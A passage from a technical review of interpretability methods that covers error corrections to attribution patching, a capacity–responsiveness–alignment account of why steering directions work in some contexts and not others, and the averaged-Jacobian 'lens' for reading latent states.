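| $\min(1,a)$, from 2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| $\sigma(a)$, from 6 to 0 | −0.015 | −0.059 | −0.498 | −0.498 |

For the sigmoid, the second-order term quadruples the estimate and still leaves it at about an eighth of the truth.

### Early comparisons with activation patching

Syed and colleagues used attribution patching to find circuits, small parts of a network that are enough to perform one task. They scored every edge (the connection from one component's output to a later component's input) and kept those with the largest estimated effects. On two of three tasks, the results matched circuits that earlier researchers had mapped by hand more closely than did those of ACDC, a slower automatic search that patches edges one at a time.

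The estimates themselves were not very accurate. For one of the three tasks, completing the documentation of a Python function, the model was small enough for Syed and colleagues to patch every edge. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the researchers concluded that the estimates overstated effects by about a factor of two. To find out why, they gradually moved the activations of the edges with the worst estimates from one prompt's value to the other's. The output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the estimates, which assumed the initial rate would continue, were too large.

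A method can rank edges usefully without estimating their effects accurately, because keeping the top edges only requires large effects to rank above small ones. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-mapped circuits are an imperfect standard of comparison. They suggest using the gradient to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

When attribution patching is used to screen components, underestimates do more harm than overestimates. Researchers will patch the top candidates anyway and discover any overestimates, but they may never patch an important component whose effect was underestimated. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for false negatives in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and found two main sources.

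One source of error is saturated attention. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can read from. The product of the query with each key is a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. When only one key varies, its weight follows the sigmoid in the table. If a head already puts nearly all its weight on one word, a small change to that word's key hardly matters, so the gradient is close to zero, but replacing the key with one from another prompt might remove the weight entirely. Kramár and colleagues avoid this problem by recomputing the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, then multiplying the actual change in the weights by the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation in total than two forward passes.

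The other source of error is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the true effect. The proposed fix, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 10, so the average can't be near zero.

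In Pythia-12B, GradDrop improved the estimates for three neurons whose effects had been badly underestimated. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if their direct and indirect effects were cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused the underestimate, it must have been between two indirect routes.

Kramár and colleagues call attribution patching with both fixes AtP\*. They compared methods by the computation needed to find and confirm the most important components. Plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives they tried, and the fixes improved it further. They recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. For averages over many prompts, they recommend only the attention fix for heads and the plain method for neurons, since cancellation tends to vary from prompt to prompt. They are less sure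 about whole layers, where a patch is a larger change. To check for effects the method missed, they patch random groups of low-ranked components and use the results to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect remaining among them.

### Splitting the error

AtP\* was judged on ranking, which left open how large the errors are and whether anyone can predict them. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, start from the part of the Taylor expansion that attribution patching throws away:

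$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation. The term $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ is the vector form of the correction that turned 2 into 3 in the first example. If the curvature changes along the path at a rate of at most $L_3$, the remainder $\Phi$ is no larger than $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$. Zhang and Wang estimated $L_3$ from three points on each path. The bound held for 82% of the component–prompt pairs they tested in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It can fail because three points may miss where the curvature changes fastest.

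A state of 4,096 numbers has a Hessian with nearly 17 million entries, but the correction can be computed without building the whole matrix. An ordinary backward pass gives the gradient $g$. The software takes the dot product $g\cdot\delta$, which is a single number, and differentiates it with respect to the activation to get the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$. Taking the dot product of $H\delta$ with $\delta$ gives the curvature along the patch. On Pythia-410M the whole procedure took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching alone.

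For long patches, one step of this kind can overshoot. The multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal steps and computes a fresh gradient and a fresh correction at the start of each. With $a_k = a + k\delta/K$, it is

$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla M(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_k)\,\delta\right]$$

For smooth functions, the error bound shrinks as $1/K^2$. The method can handle saturation because later steps start beyond the flat part. For $\min(1,a)$, five steps give −0.8. The single-step correction gave 0, and the true value is −1.

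Zhang and Wang also use the correction to judge whether the original estimate is trustworthy. Their reliability score is the size of the correction relative to the estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

A score well below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means that curvature could double the estimate or cancel it. For $a^2$ the score is 0.5, which is exactly the error as a fraction of the estimate. For the saturated sigmoid the score is about 3, which correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable, though the true error is about 33 times the estimate. For $\min(1,a)$ the estimate is zero, and Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite. So the score can flag a saturated component whose estimate the single-step correction does not fix.

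### Where the curvature comes from

A component's own curvature is a poor guide to the error. A neuron applies a known curved function $f$ to its input $z$, so its local curvature, the second derivative $f''(z)$, is easy to compute. But Zhang and Wang found that local curvature was almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$) with the curvature of the final output with respect to the same input, which was 2 to 66 times as large across three model families. Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than leaving them uncorrected.

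The error therefore depends mostly on how later layers respond to the patch. Two neurons with the same activation function, at the same point on its curve, can have estimates of very different accuracy because different computations follow them. This also limits AtP\*, because its attention fix handles the nonlinearity right next to the patched component but still approximates everything after it as linear.

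### How large the errors are

The tests covered three kinds of task, using GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models with 124 million to nine billion parameters. In indirect object identification, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Greater-Than, it completes a date range such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the third task, it recalls facts. The patches came from prompts with swapped names for the first task, and from prompts with a random word in one position for the other two.

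Attribution patching was already quite accurate for a typical attention head. The correction reduced the median error from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M, from 5.1% to 1.3% in GPT-2, from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 7.4% to 0.8% in Gemma-2-2B. For neurons in Pythia-410M, the median error was about 4% when patching the output and 35% when patching the input, before the curved function. The correction reduced the input error to 12%. Errors were largest for whole residual-stream states, with medians of 45% in Pythia-410M and 42% in GPT-2, falling to about 14% in both after correction. An uncorrected estimate of what an entire latent state does, rather than one head, is therefore likely to be well off.

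Attribution patching is less accurate for the heads with the largest effects, which matter most. The next table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of effects across heads. GIM, in the last column, is a method that changes the backward pass.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points | GIM |
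|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | 30.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run | 71.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run | 89.5 |

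On indirect object identification, five steps remove most of the error in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, the patches are so long that a single step more than doubles the error. Five steps reverse that increase but do not improve much on the raw estimate. No method works well on factual recall, where each leaves about half the error range in the larger models.

With enough points, integrated gradients must reproduce the measured effect, so it is odd that it leaves so much error. For Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, going from 10 points to 35 raised the error from 17.3% to 18.5%. Too few points therefore can't be the whole explanation, and part of the disagreement may have nothing to do with curvature. Zhang and Wang's results support the correction as an improvement on the raw estimate, but their theory doesn't explain all the remaining error.

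They left out integrated gradients for the larger models because it would have taken too long. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so 10 points per head means 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days of GPU time per task. The one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours. It is fast partly because it computes one Hessian-vector product with all components shifted together and reads off each component's share. That share includes the component's interactions with all the others, which patching it alone would not produce, so this shortcut may make the correction less accurate.

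### Flagging the bad estimates

The reliability score is useful as a warning but raises many false alarms. On 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang flagged every component with a score above 0.3. This caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had estimates that far off. Most of the score's mistakes involved the components with the smallest patches or effects. Outside the lowest quarter, the score separated good estimates from bad almost perfectly.

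Correcting only the flagged components can keep most of the benefit with less computation if the threshold is low enough. For GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting everything, with 28% of the computation. In a broader set of tests with a threshold of 0.3, the median error fell by only 10% to 30%, depending on the model.

Correcting an attribution patching estimate can change which heads a circuit includes. In GPT-2, for example, head 11 in layer 4 detects repeated names, and activation patching ranks its effect on the indirect-object task seventh among the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated that effect at 0.174, compared with a measured value of 0.765, and ranked the head 27th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, far above the threshold. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, so a circuit made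 of the top 20 heads would now include it. Before the correction, that circuit contained 19 of the 20 heads that activation patching ranks highest, and afterward it contained all 20.

On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2, the five-step correction raised the overlap with the true top five heads from 70% to 83%. Over the whole ranking, attribution patching's Kendall rank correlation with the measured effects was between 0.35 and 0.72, but the one-step correction changed it by at most 0.015. The gains are concentrated among heads close to the cut-off for a circuit.

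### Learning the errors from a few real patches

A follow-up paper, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), gets the correction from experiments instead of second derivatives. Its method, Guided-AP, relies on the errors of many components having the same sign on a given prompt. It patches a small sample of components, takes the median error and shifts every unmeasured estimate by that amount. It uses its remaining patching runs on the components with the largest estimates, whose values are then exact.

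The sample has to include ordinary components. Shifting the estimates by the median error of the largest ones alone gave worse results than no shift in eight of nine tests. With a mixed sample and 256 patches per layer, the average error on neurons fell by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B and by 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same time to patch the components with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, 256 patches cover only 1% of a layer's neurons. On a set of Gemma prompts, Guided-AP also had lower error than the Hessian-vector correction and integrated gradients at the settings tested.

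Errors also recur across prompts, so a component's average error on some prompts can be used to correct its average estimate on others. This correction reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% for factual recall, but raised it by 52% for indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because the patches used to learn the correction favoured cases with large estimates.

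### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Another family of methods still multiplies the gradient by the change, but alters how the software computes the gradient. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses a replacement model that gives the same outputs as the original but has different rules for the backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that these rules treat certain factors as constants, as the detached Jacobian does. The approach comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing an output among its inputs. In tests on eight models with the indirect-object task, Jafari and colleagues found that RelP matched activation patching better than attribution patching did, particularly for the residual stream and the outputs of feed-forward networks. Zhang and Wang measured some of the largest errors in these components.

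GIM, by Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, makes three changes: it adjusts the softmax gradient, freezes the scaling factor in normalisation layers and normalises the gradients. The softmax change deals with what they call attention self-repair. Suppose a head reads the same information from two positions and gives each a weight of one half. If $w_i$ are the weights and $v_i$ the vectors the head reads, the derivative of the head's output with respect to the score at position $i$ is

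$$w_i\Big(v_i - \sum_j w_j v_j\Big)$$

When the two vectors are identical, the bracket is zero. Lowering one score only moves weight to the other position, which supplies the same information. Edin and colleagues consider the zero gradient an underestimate of the positions' influence, because the head depends on the two together.

But zero is the correct estimate for the effect of patching one position alone. This helps explain why reports on GIM conflict. Edin and colleagues report state-of-the-art results at locating circuits, where components act in combination. Zhang and Wang judged GIM by the effects of patching one head at a time and found it significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Even for single heads, the result depends on which heads are included. Across all heads in Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%, slightly better than AtP\* at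 2.9%, while the Hessian-vector correction reduced it to 1.0%.

The usual benchmark for circuits is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from 2025, which runs the model with only the selected edges intact and scores the resulting behavior. Zhang and Wang used MIB to compare the five-step correction with edge attribution patching and with a variant that averages gradients while moving all components together. The five-step correction beat both on both of MIB's measures in five of six settings. The exception was the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-2B, where it scored 2.15 for recovered performance and the gradient-averaging variant scored 3.29. These runs did not include RelP or GIM, so they don't show which method is best for circuits.

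| Method | What it adds to attribution patching | Approximate cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | nothing | two forward passes, one backward | saturation, cancellation, curvature downstream |
| AtP\* | exact attention weights; backward passes that skip one layer at a time | under two extra forward passes, plus one backward pass per layer | treats later layers as linear |
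| Integrated gradients | gradients along the whole path | one pass per point, per component | too slow for large models |
| Hessian-vector correction | curvature at the starting point | about three times attribution patching | overshoots on long patches; misses sharp saturation |
| Multi-step correction | curvature at several points | grows with the number of steps | little gain on factual recall |
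| RelP | different backward rules | one altered backward pass | fewer published comparisons of single effects |
| GIM | different softmax and normalisation gradients | about the same as attribution patching | often worse for single heads |
| Guided-AP | errors measured on a sample | 256 patches per layer in the main tests | learned averages can transfer badly |

### The same method on two robot models

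A result on one model may not hold for another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. They altered the instructions in five ways, such as replacing a word with a synonym, swapping "left" and "right" or deleting the text. They then compared the estimated and measured effects of patching the attention output at different layers of the part that generates movements. Both effects were changes in the model's error relative to a demonstrated movement.

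For NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, the estimates correlated strongly with the measured effects, at 0.946. For π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some estimates also had the wrong sign. When the researchers swapped directions in the instruction, the measured effects at several of π0.5's layers were strongly negative, but attribution patching estimated them as close to zero or slightly positive, at most 0.0013. Someone relying on the gradient would have ranked direction words as having the largest positive effect of all the changes.

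Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that direction words may trigger a threshold or saturation in π0.5. That can't fully explain the result, because leaving these words out raised the rank correlation only from 0.10 to 0.25. The two models take in language through different kinds of attention, but they also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause. The size of the patched components doesn't explain the difference either, since the researchers patched whole-layer outputs in both models. They learned which model's estimates to trust only by patching a subset of the layers in each.

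## Why the same direction matters in one context and not in another

Because a network's gradients depend on the prompt, moving an internal state in a given direction can strongly affect the output on one prompt and barely affect it on another. This matters for oversight because researchers usually find a direction once, from a set of examples, and then use it on every prompt.

### Detecting a concept without influencing it

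A common way to find a direction for a concept is to average the states from texts that express it and subtract the average from texts that don't, which is called the difference in means. Another way is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that tells the two sets of states apart, and use its weights as the direction. Neither method accounts for what the later layers do with the state.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma-2-2B about places that don't exist, with questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the fake places from real ones perfectly, yet the model invented an answer about 70% of the time. When the researchers added the difference-in-means direction to the residual stream, the model refused less often. It should have refused more often if the direction that detects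 a fake also controlled the response.

When asked for JSON, a data format, the model always wrapped it in code fences (marks that set off a block of code). A single direction, built from the model's unembedding weights for an opening brace and for a fence, both separated fenced output from clean output and, when added, removed the fences on every query tested.

Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling one does not predict whether steering will work. The two directions for fake entities were nearly perpendicular in all four models they compared, but a small Llama among them refused every question about a fake entity, while Gemma mostly made things up. Even for format, a difference-in-means direction was nearly perpendicular to the one that worked. Most of these experiments used only 20 to 55 questions per condition, and no model had more than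 nine billion parameters.

### From a nudge to a concept's probability

The angle between two directions accounts for neither the prompt nor the later layers. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) include both by differentiating the probability of a concept's words. They represent a concept as a list of tokens, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal, and measure its expression as the total probability of those tokens. This is $r^\top p$, where $r$ is a vector with 1 for each token on the list and 0 for every other token, and $p$ contains the model's next-token probabilities.

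Adding a small vector $v$ to a state changes the logits by about $Jv$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to that state. Softmax then raises a token's probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, with each token weighted by its probability:

$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i\Big[(Jv)_i - \sum_j p_j (Jv)_j\Big]$$

Summing this over the concept's tokens gives the covariance between $r$ and $Jv$ under the distribution $p$. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

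$$r^\top \Delta p \;\approx\; \mathrm{Cov}_p(r, Jv) \;=\; \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}}\;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\;\underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

Capacity measures how much moving along $v$ changes the output. Responsiveness measures how much the concept's probability can move in that context. If the concept's tokens have total probability $P$, responsiveness equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, which is largest when $P$ is one half and small when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain. Alignment ranges from −1 to 1 and measures whether the change favours the concept's tokens or others.

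Suppose there are only three tokens and the concept consists of the first:

| Probabilities | Logit changes | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Estimated change in the concept's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | +1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, +1, 0 | 0.458 | 0.5 | −0.655 | −0.15 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | +1, +1, +1 | 0 | 0.5 | undefined | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.594, 0.396 | +1, 0, 0 | 0.0995 | 0.0995 | 1 | 0.0099 |

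Raising every logit equally does not change the output probabilities. The last row has the same logit change as the first, but the effect is 25 times smaller. Capacity and responsiveness both fall there because a token with a probability of 1% contributes little to either standard deviation. The factors are therefore not independent, and Shafran and Geva found that low responsiveness seldom occurs with high capacity in real text.

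The same formula covers effects on later tokens if we take $J$ and $p$ at the later position. It does not cover influence that passes through the text in between.

### How few directions carry the influence

The experiments used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, at five depths from 20% to 95% of the way through each model. They covered 50 concepts, including expressions of trust and geographic locations. For each concept, another language model completed 304 sentence openings, such as "The main takeaway is", and wrote one neutral completion per opening. Each concept's list contained the tokens that occurred in its completions but never in the neutral ones. These lists inevitably include some incidental words, so the measured expression is only a rough proxy for the concept.

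To see how capacity varies with direction, Shafran and Geva collect it into one matrix:

$$G = J^\top F J, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

The capacity of a direction $v$ is $\sqrt{v^\top G v}$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $G$ describe how sensitivity is spread over perpendicular directions, and the effective number of directions is $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$. Two equal eigenvalues give 2, while eigenvalues of 9 and 1 give about 1.2.

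The median effective number was 23.3 for Qwen, 24.8 for Gemma, 30.1 for Mistral and 47.2 for Llama, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. It was 8 to 13 in early layers and 37 to 97 in late ones.

Thousands of weak directions can still have some effect on the output, so Shafran and Geva's conclusion that only this small subspace affects it is too strong. But the typical concept direction overlaps little with the most influential directions. If 25 of Gemma's 3,584 dimensions shared all the influence equally, the best direction would have about 12 times the capacity of a random one. Across the models, difference-in-means directions had only 1.9 times the capacity of random directions, and linear probes had 1.4 times.

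Other measurements also find few influential directions. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports an effective number of 6.7 out of 4,096 from the first layer to the final state of Llama-3.1-8B. In another model, OLMo, the number fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after, so training produces much of the concentration. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) finds 57 directions above a sensitivity threshold in a Llama model and 139 in a Qwen model. A steering vector (one that researchers add to a state to change behaviour) is therefore not unique, because adding a component that has no influence on the output gives a different vector with the same first-order effect.

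These counts are for individual contexts, and pooling sensitivity over many texts gives a far larger number. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) estimates that about 1,990 of the 2,304 dimensions at one layer of Gemma-2-2B influence the output on general text. The estimate is indirect, and its uncertainty interval runs from 545 to 5,130, so the upper end exceeds the number of dimensions available. It is still consistent with each context using a few directions that differ between contexts. Averaging the Jacobians themselves lets effects that differ between contexts cancel, and *Shaped SAEs* (2026) shows that this again leaves a small number of dominant directions at the same layer.

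### Words that the context already allows

If low responsiveness limits steering, most of the probability that steering adds should go to tokens that were already likely. Shafran and Geva tested this by adding directions to the state at increasing strengths and having a language model rate the fluency of the resulting text. As long as fluency stayed at 0.8 or above on a scale from 0 to 1, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were most likely before steering. Random directions gave similar results, which suggests that the restriction comes from the context rather than the direction.

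That figure is less striking than it looks because the top 2.5% of Gemma's 256,000-token vocabulary is 6,400 tokens, which usually hold nearly all the probability before steering. The result shows that steering rarely produces fluent text from words the context had made very unlikely, but steering may still be able to choose among more than a handful of obvious continuations.

A strong enough push can also overcome low responsiveness. For the token with probability 0.01 in the table, raising its logit by 5 increases its probability to about 0.60, whereas the first-order estimate is an increase of only 0.05. But in a real model, such a push tends to disturb everything else too. In Llama and Mistral, much of the added probability went to unlikely tokens only at strengths that had already damaged fluency. In Gemma and Qwen, most of it went to likely tokens even at such strengths.

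### One concept, many directions

The best-aligned direction for a concept is the one that raises the concept's probability most for a given overall disturbance of the output. Alignment would add little if this direction were the same in every context, so Shafran and Geva computed it separately at each position in eight neutral texts per concept. In early layers, the directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly perpendicular. They became more similar in later layers, but in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2.

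Directions that look different could still have the same effect, so the researchers also applied each direction in other contexts. A transferred direction had less than a tenth of the alignment of the new context's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later layers.

A direction's effect also depends on where in the prompt it is added. One example is the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" with a difference-in-means direction for "green". The last position has the highest capacity, because the model's prediction is computed from there, but the direction's alignment is only 0.14 at that position, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Adding the direction at "green", seven positions back, therefore has 3.2 times as large a first-order effect on the probability that the model answers "green" as adding it at the last position. Responsiveness is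 the same at both positions because the prompt and the predicted token are the same.

How much a concept direction influences the output therefore depends on the direction, the context and the computation that remains between the state and the output. The failure to control invented answers is consistent with this. A direction can be perfectly readable and still have low capacity, or have high capacity but favour the wrong words. Negative alignment is a plausible explanation, since adding the fake-entity direction reduced refusals, but Galeone and colleagues did not measure alignment.

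A direction's average influence across contexts is often good enough for practical use, since steering with a fixed vector sometimes works. But the average can hide contexts where the direction does the opposite of what its label suggests. *FishBack* (2026), which uses the output distribution to choose steering directions, cites five studies that found that steering by adding a vector is fragile across layers, strengths and inputs.

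### What happens when one factor is low

To measure how much each factor matters, Shafran and Geva used 16,000 passages of web text, each 256 tokens long. They added each concept's difference-in-means direction at one of the last eight positions and measured the actual change in the concept's probability at the last position. For each model, layer and concept, they compared the quarter of cases where a factor was largest with the quarter where it was smallest.

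The effect of steering was largest when capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all high. Low capacity alone reduced it by 84%, and low responsiveness alone by 95%. Low alignment could reverse it, so that adding a concept's own direction made the concept less likely. With all three low, the effect was practically zero. Exactly one factor was low in 26% to 31% of the cases compared, so this is a common way for steering to fail.

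The three factors multiply as a matter of algebra, but the experiment shows that factors computed from derivatives can separate large effects from small ones when the intervention is real. The percentages also depend on how much each factor varies in this text, so the gap between 95% and 84% doesn't mean that responsiveness is inherently more important than capacity.

The estimate also helps decide where to intervene. In another test, the researchers steered only a quarter of the positions at each generation step. Steering the positions with the largest estimated effect worked better than steering random ones in 19 of 20 settings, by 44% on average. Steering those with the smallest estimated effect worked 15.5% worse than random.

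### How far the estimate extends to large changes

Capacity also predicts the total change in the output, measured by the KL divergence. For a step of size $\alpha$ along $v$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, v^\top G v$$

Shafran and Geva compared this prediction with the measured divergence for 64 random directions, at strengths from 0.3 to 128. The prediction grows about 180,000-fold over that range, and they report that the measured values follow it closely in all four models. Agreement generally improved for later output positions, except in Qwen.

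This seems to conflict with Zhang and Wang's finding that attribution patching had median errors above 40% for whole residual-stream states, but the two tests move the state in different directions. A random direction lies almost entirely among the insensitive ones, so even a long step may not change the model's computation much. A patch from another prompt moves the state towards one that leads to a different output. The KL divergence also measures only the size of the change, not which tokens gained probability, so it doesn't test alignment. And a strength of 128 is not equally large in every model, because some have much longer state vectors than others.

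In some known cases, a small derivative goes with a large effect. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the state just after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's. The output barely changed within a region and then changed sharply at its boundary, which a derivative taken well inside the region doesn't reveal. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes the same resistance to small changes and finds it stronger when more layers lie between the change and the measurement. Shafran and Geva tested no layers earlier than a fifth of the way through each model, so their results don't cover the first few layers, where such regions should be most pronounced.

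There is therefore good evidence that the first-order account can rank positions and contexts by how strongly a direction will affect the output, but weaker evidence that it can predict how large the effect will be when a concept is deliberately changed by a large amount.

### Probes restricted to influential directions

If ordinary probes fail at steering because they use directions that don't affect the model's output, removing those directions should help. Shafran and Geva averaged the matrix $G$ over a concept's training texts and kept its 128 most influential directions. They then trained a linear probe, which they called a causal probe, using only those directions.

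Causal probes were slightly worse than ordinary probes at detecting concepts (median accuracy of 90.4% against 93.8%) but considerably better at steering. Another language model scored the steered text for concept expression and fluency, and the median combined score rose by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. The gain came mostly from stronger expression of the concept and was largest in early and middle layers.

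Causal probes steered better than ordinary linear probes, but ordinary probes steered poorly, and causal probes often did only about as well as the difference in means, which requires no derivatives. Causal probes are more useful for explaining why ordinary probes fail at steering. A probe trained only to classify can rely on any difference between the two sets of texts, including differences that later layers ignore. Restricting the probe to influential directions lowered its accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points, so most of the information it needed to recognise a concept was also available in directions that affect the output.

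## Averaging influence over many contexts: the Jacobian lens

If the best direction for a concept changes from one context to the next, a derivative from a single prompt is a poor guide to what a state does in general. One response is to compute the derivative in many contexts and keep only what they share. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called the Jacobian lens. The lens turns a latent state into a ranked list of the words that such a state would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some checks on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and on Opus models.

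### From many Jacobians to one matrix

Take a state $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. A small nudge to it shifts the final layer's state at position $t$ and, through attention, at every later position $t'$. Each pair of positions has a Jacobian that describes this shift. The lens averages these Jacobians over all pairs with $t' \geq t$ and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to the model's original training data:

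$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\sum_{t}\sum_{t' \geq t} \frac{\partial z^{(p)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $p$ runs over the sequences, $z$ is the final layer's state and $N$ is the number of Jacobians in the sum. The average is one square matrix for each layer. Because the text of each sequence stays fixed, the average leaves out any influence that passes through the model's choice of tokens.

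Computing the matrices takes one backward pass per prompt for each coordinate of the final state. For a model with 4,096 numbers per state, 1,000 prompts therefore need about 4.1 million passes, which the software runs in batches. Once this is done, reading a state takes one matrix multiplication per layer. The readout is

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

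where norm is the model's final rescaling and $W_U$ is the unembedding. This amounts to replacing all the layers after $\ell$ with one fixed linear map.

Each vocabulary token's row in the matrix $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction in the residual stream, which Gurnee and colleagues call the token's J-lens vector. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the dot product of this vector with the state. The vector is an average rate of change, and multiplying it by the state gives the token's score as a contribution. A high score for "spider" therefore involves extrapolating from tiny nudges to the whole state, and from average text to the prompt at hand. Only intervening on the model's state as it processes that prompt can test whether these extrapolations hold.

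### What the average keeps and what it loses

When a prompt asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, nudging the model's internal state towards "spider" raises the score for "8", but on most other prompts it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single prompt's Jacobian mixes a general disposition to say a word with how that context uses the concept, and that averaging over many contexts isolates the disposition. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whom Anthropic invited to comment, call averaging the "conceptual heart" of the method in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

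Because the lens averages over contexts, it can miss a state's largest influence on a given prompt. Suppose one direction raises the score for "spider" by 1 in each of four contexts. Another raises it by 6 in the first context, lowers it by 6 in the second and has no effect in the other two. The averages are 1 and 0, so the lens gives the second direction no weight, even though its effect in the first context is six times as large. Averaging also nearly erases the effect of a direction that matters in only one context out of a thousand.

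An averaged direction is useful if it pushes the right way in most contexts, even if it isn't the best direction in any of them. But Shafran and Geva found the least agreement between contexts in early layers, so averaging should work worst there, and Gurnee and colleagues do report that readouts from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise.

One experiment fits the idea of a disposition particularly well. The researchers told the model that they might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the states at the user's message. The model said "lightning" only when its answer reached the point of naming the thought. Across 100 concepts, it named the planted one in most trials.

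### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, so it assumes that the later layers add nothing. This is reasonable near the end of the model but fails further back, because later layers also change how the residual stream represents things. The tuned lens instead learns a map for each layer by training it to match the model's final prediction. This rewards the map for predicting the answer even when the model has not yet computed it.

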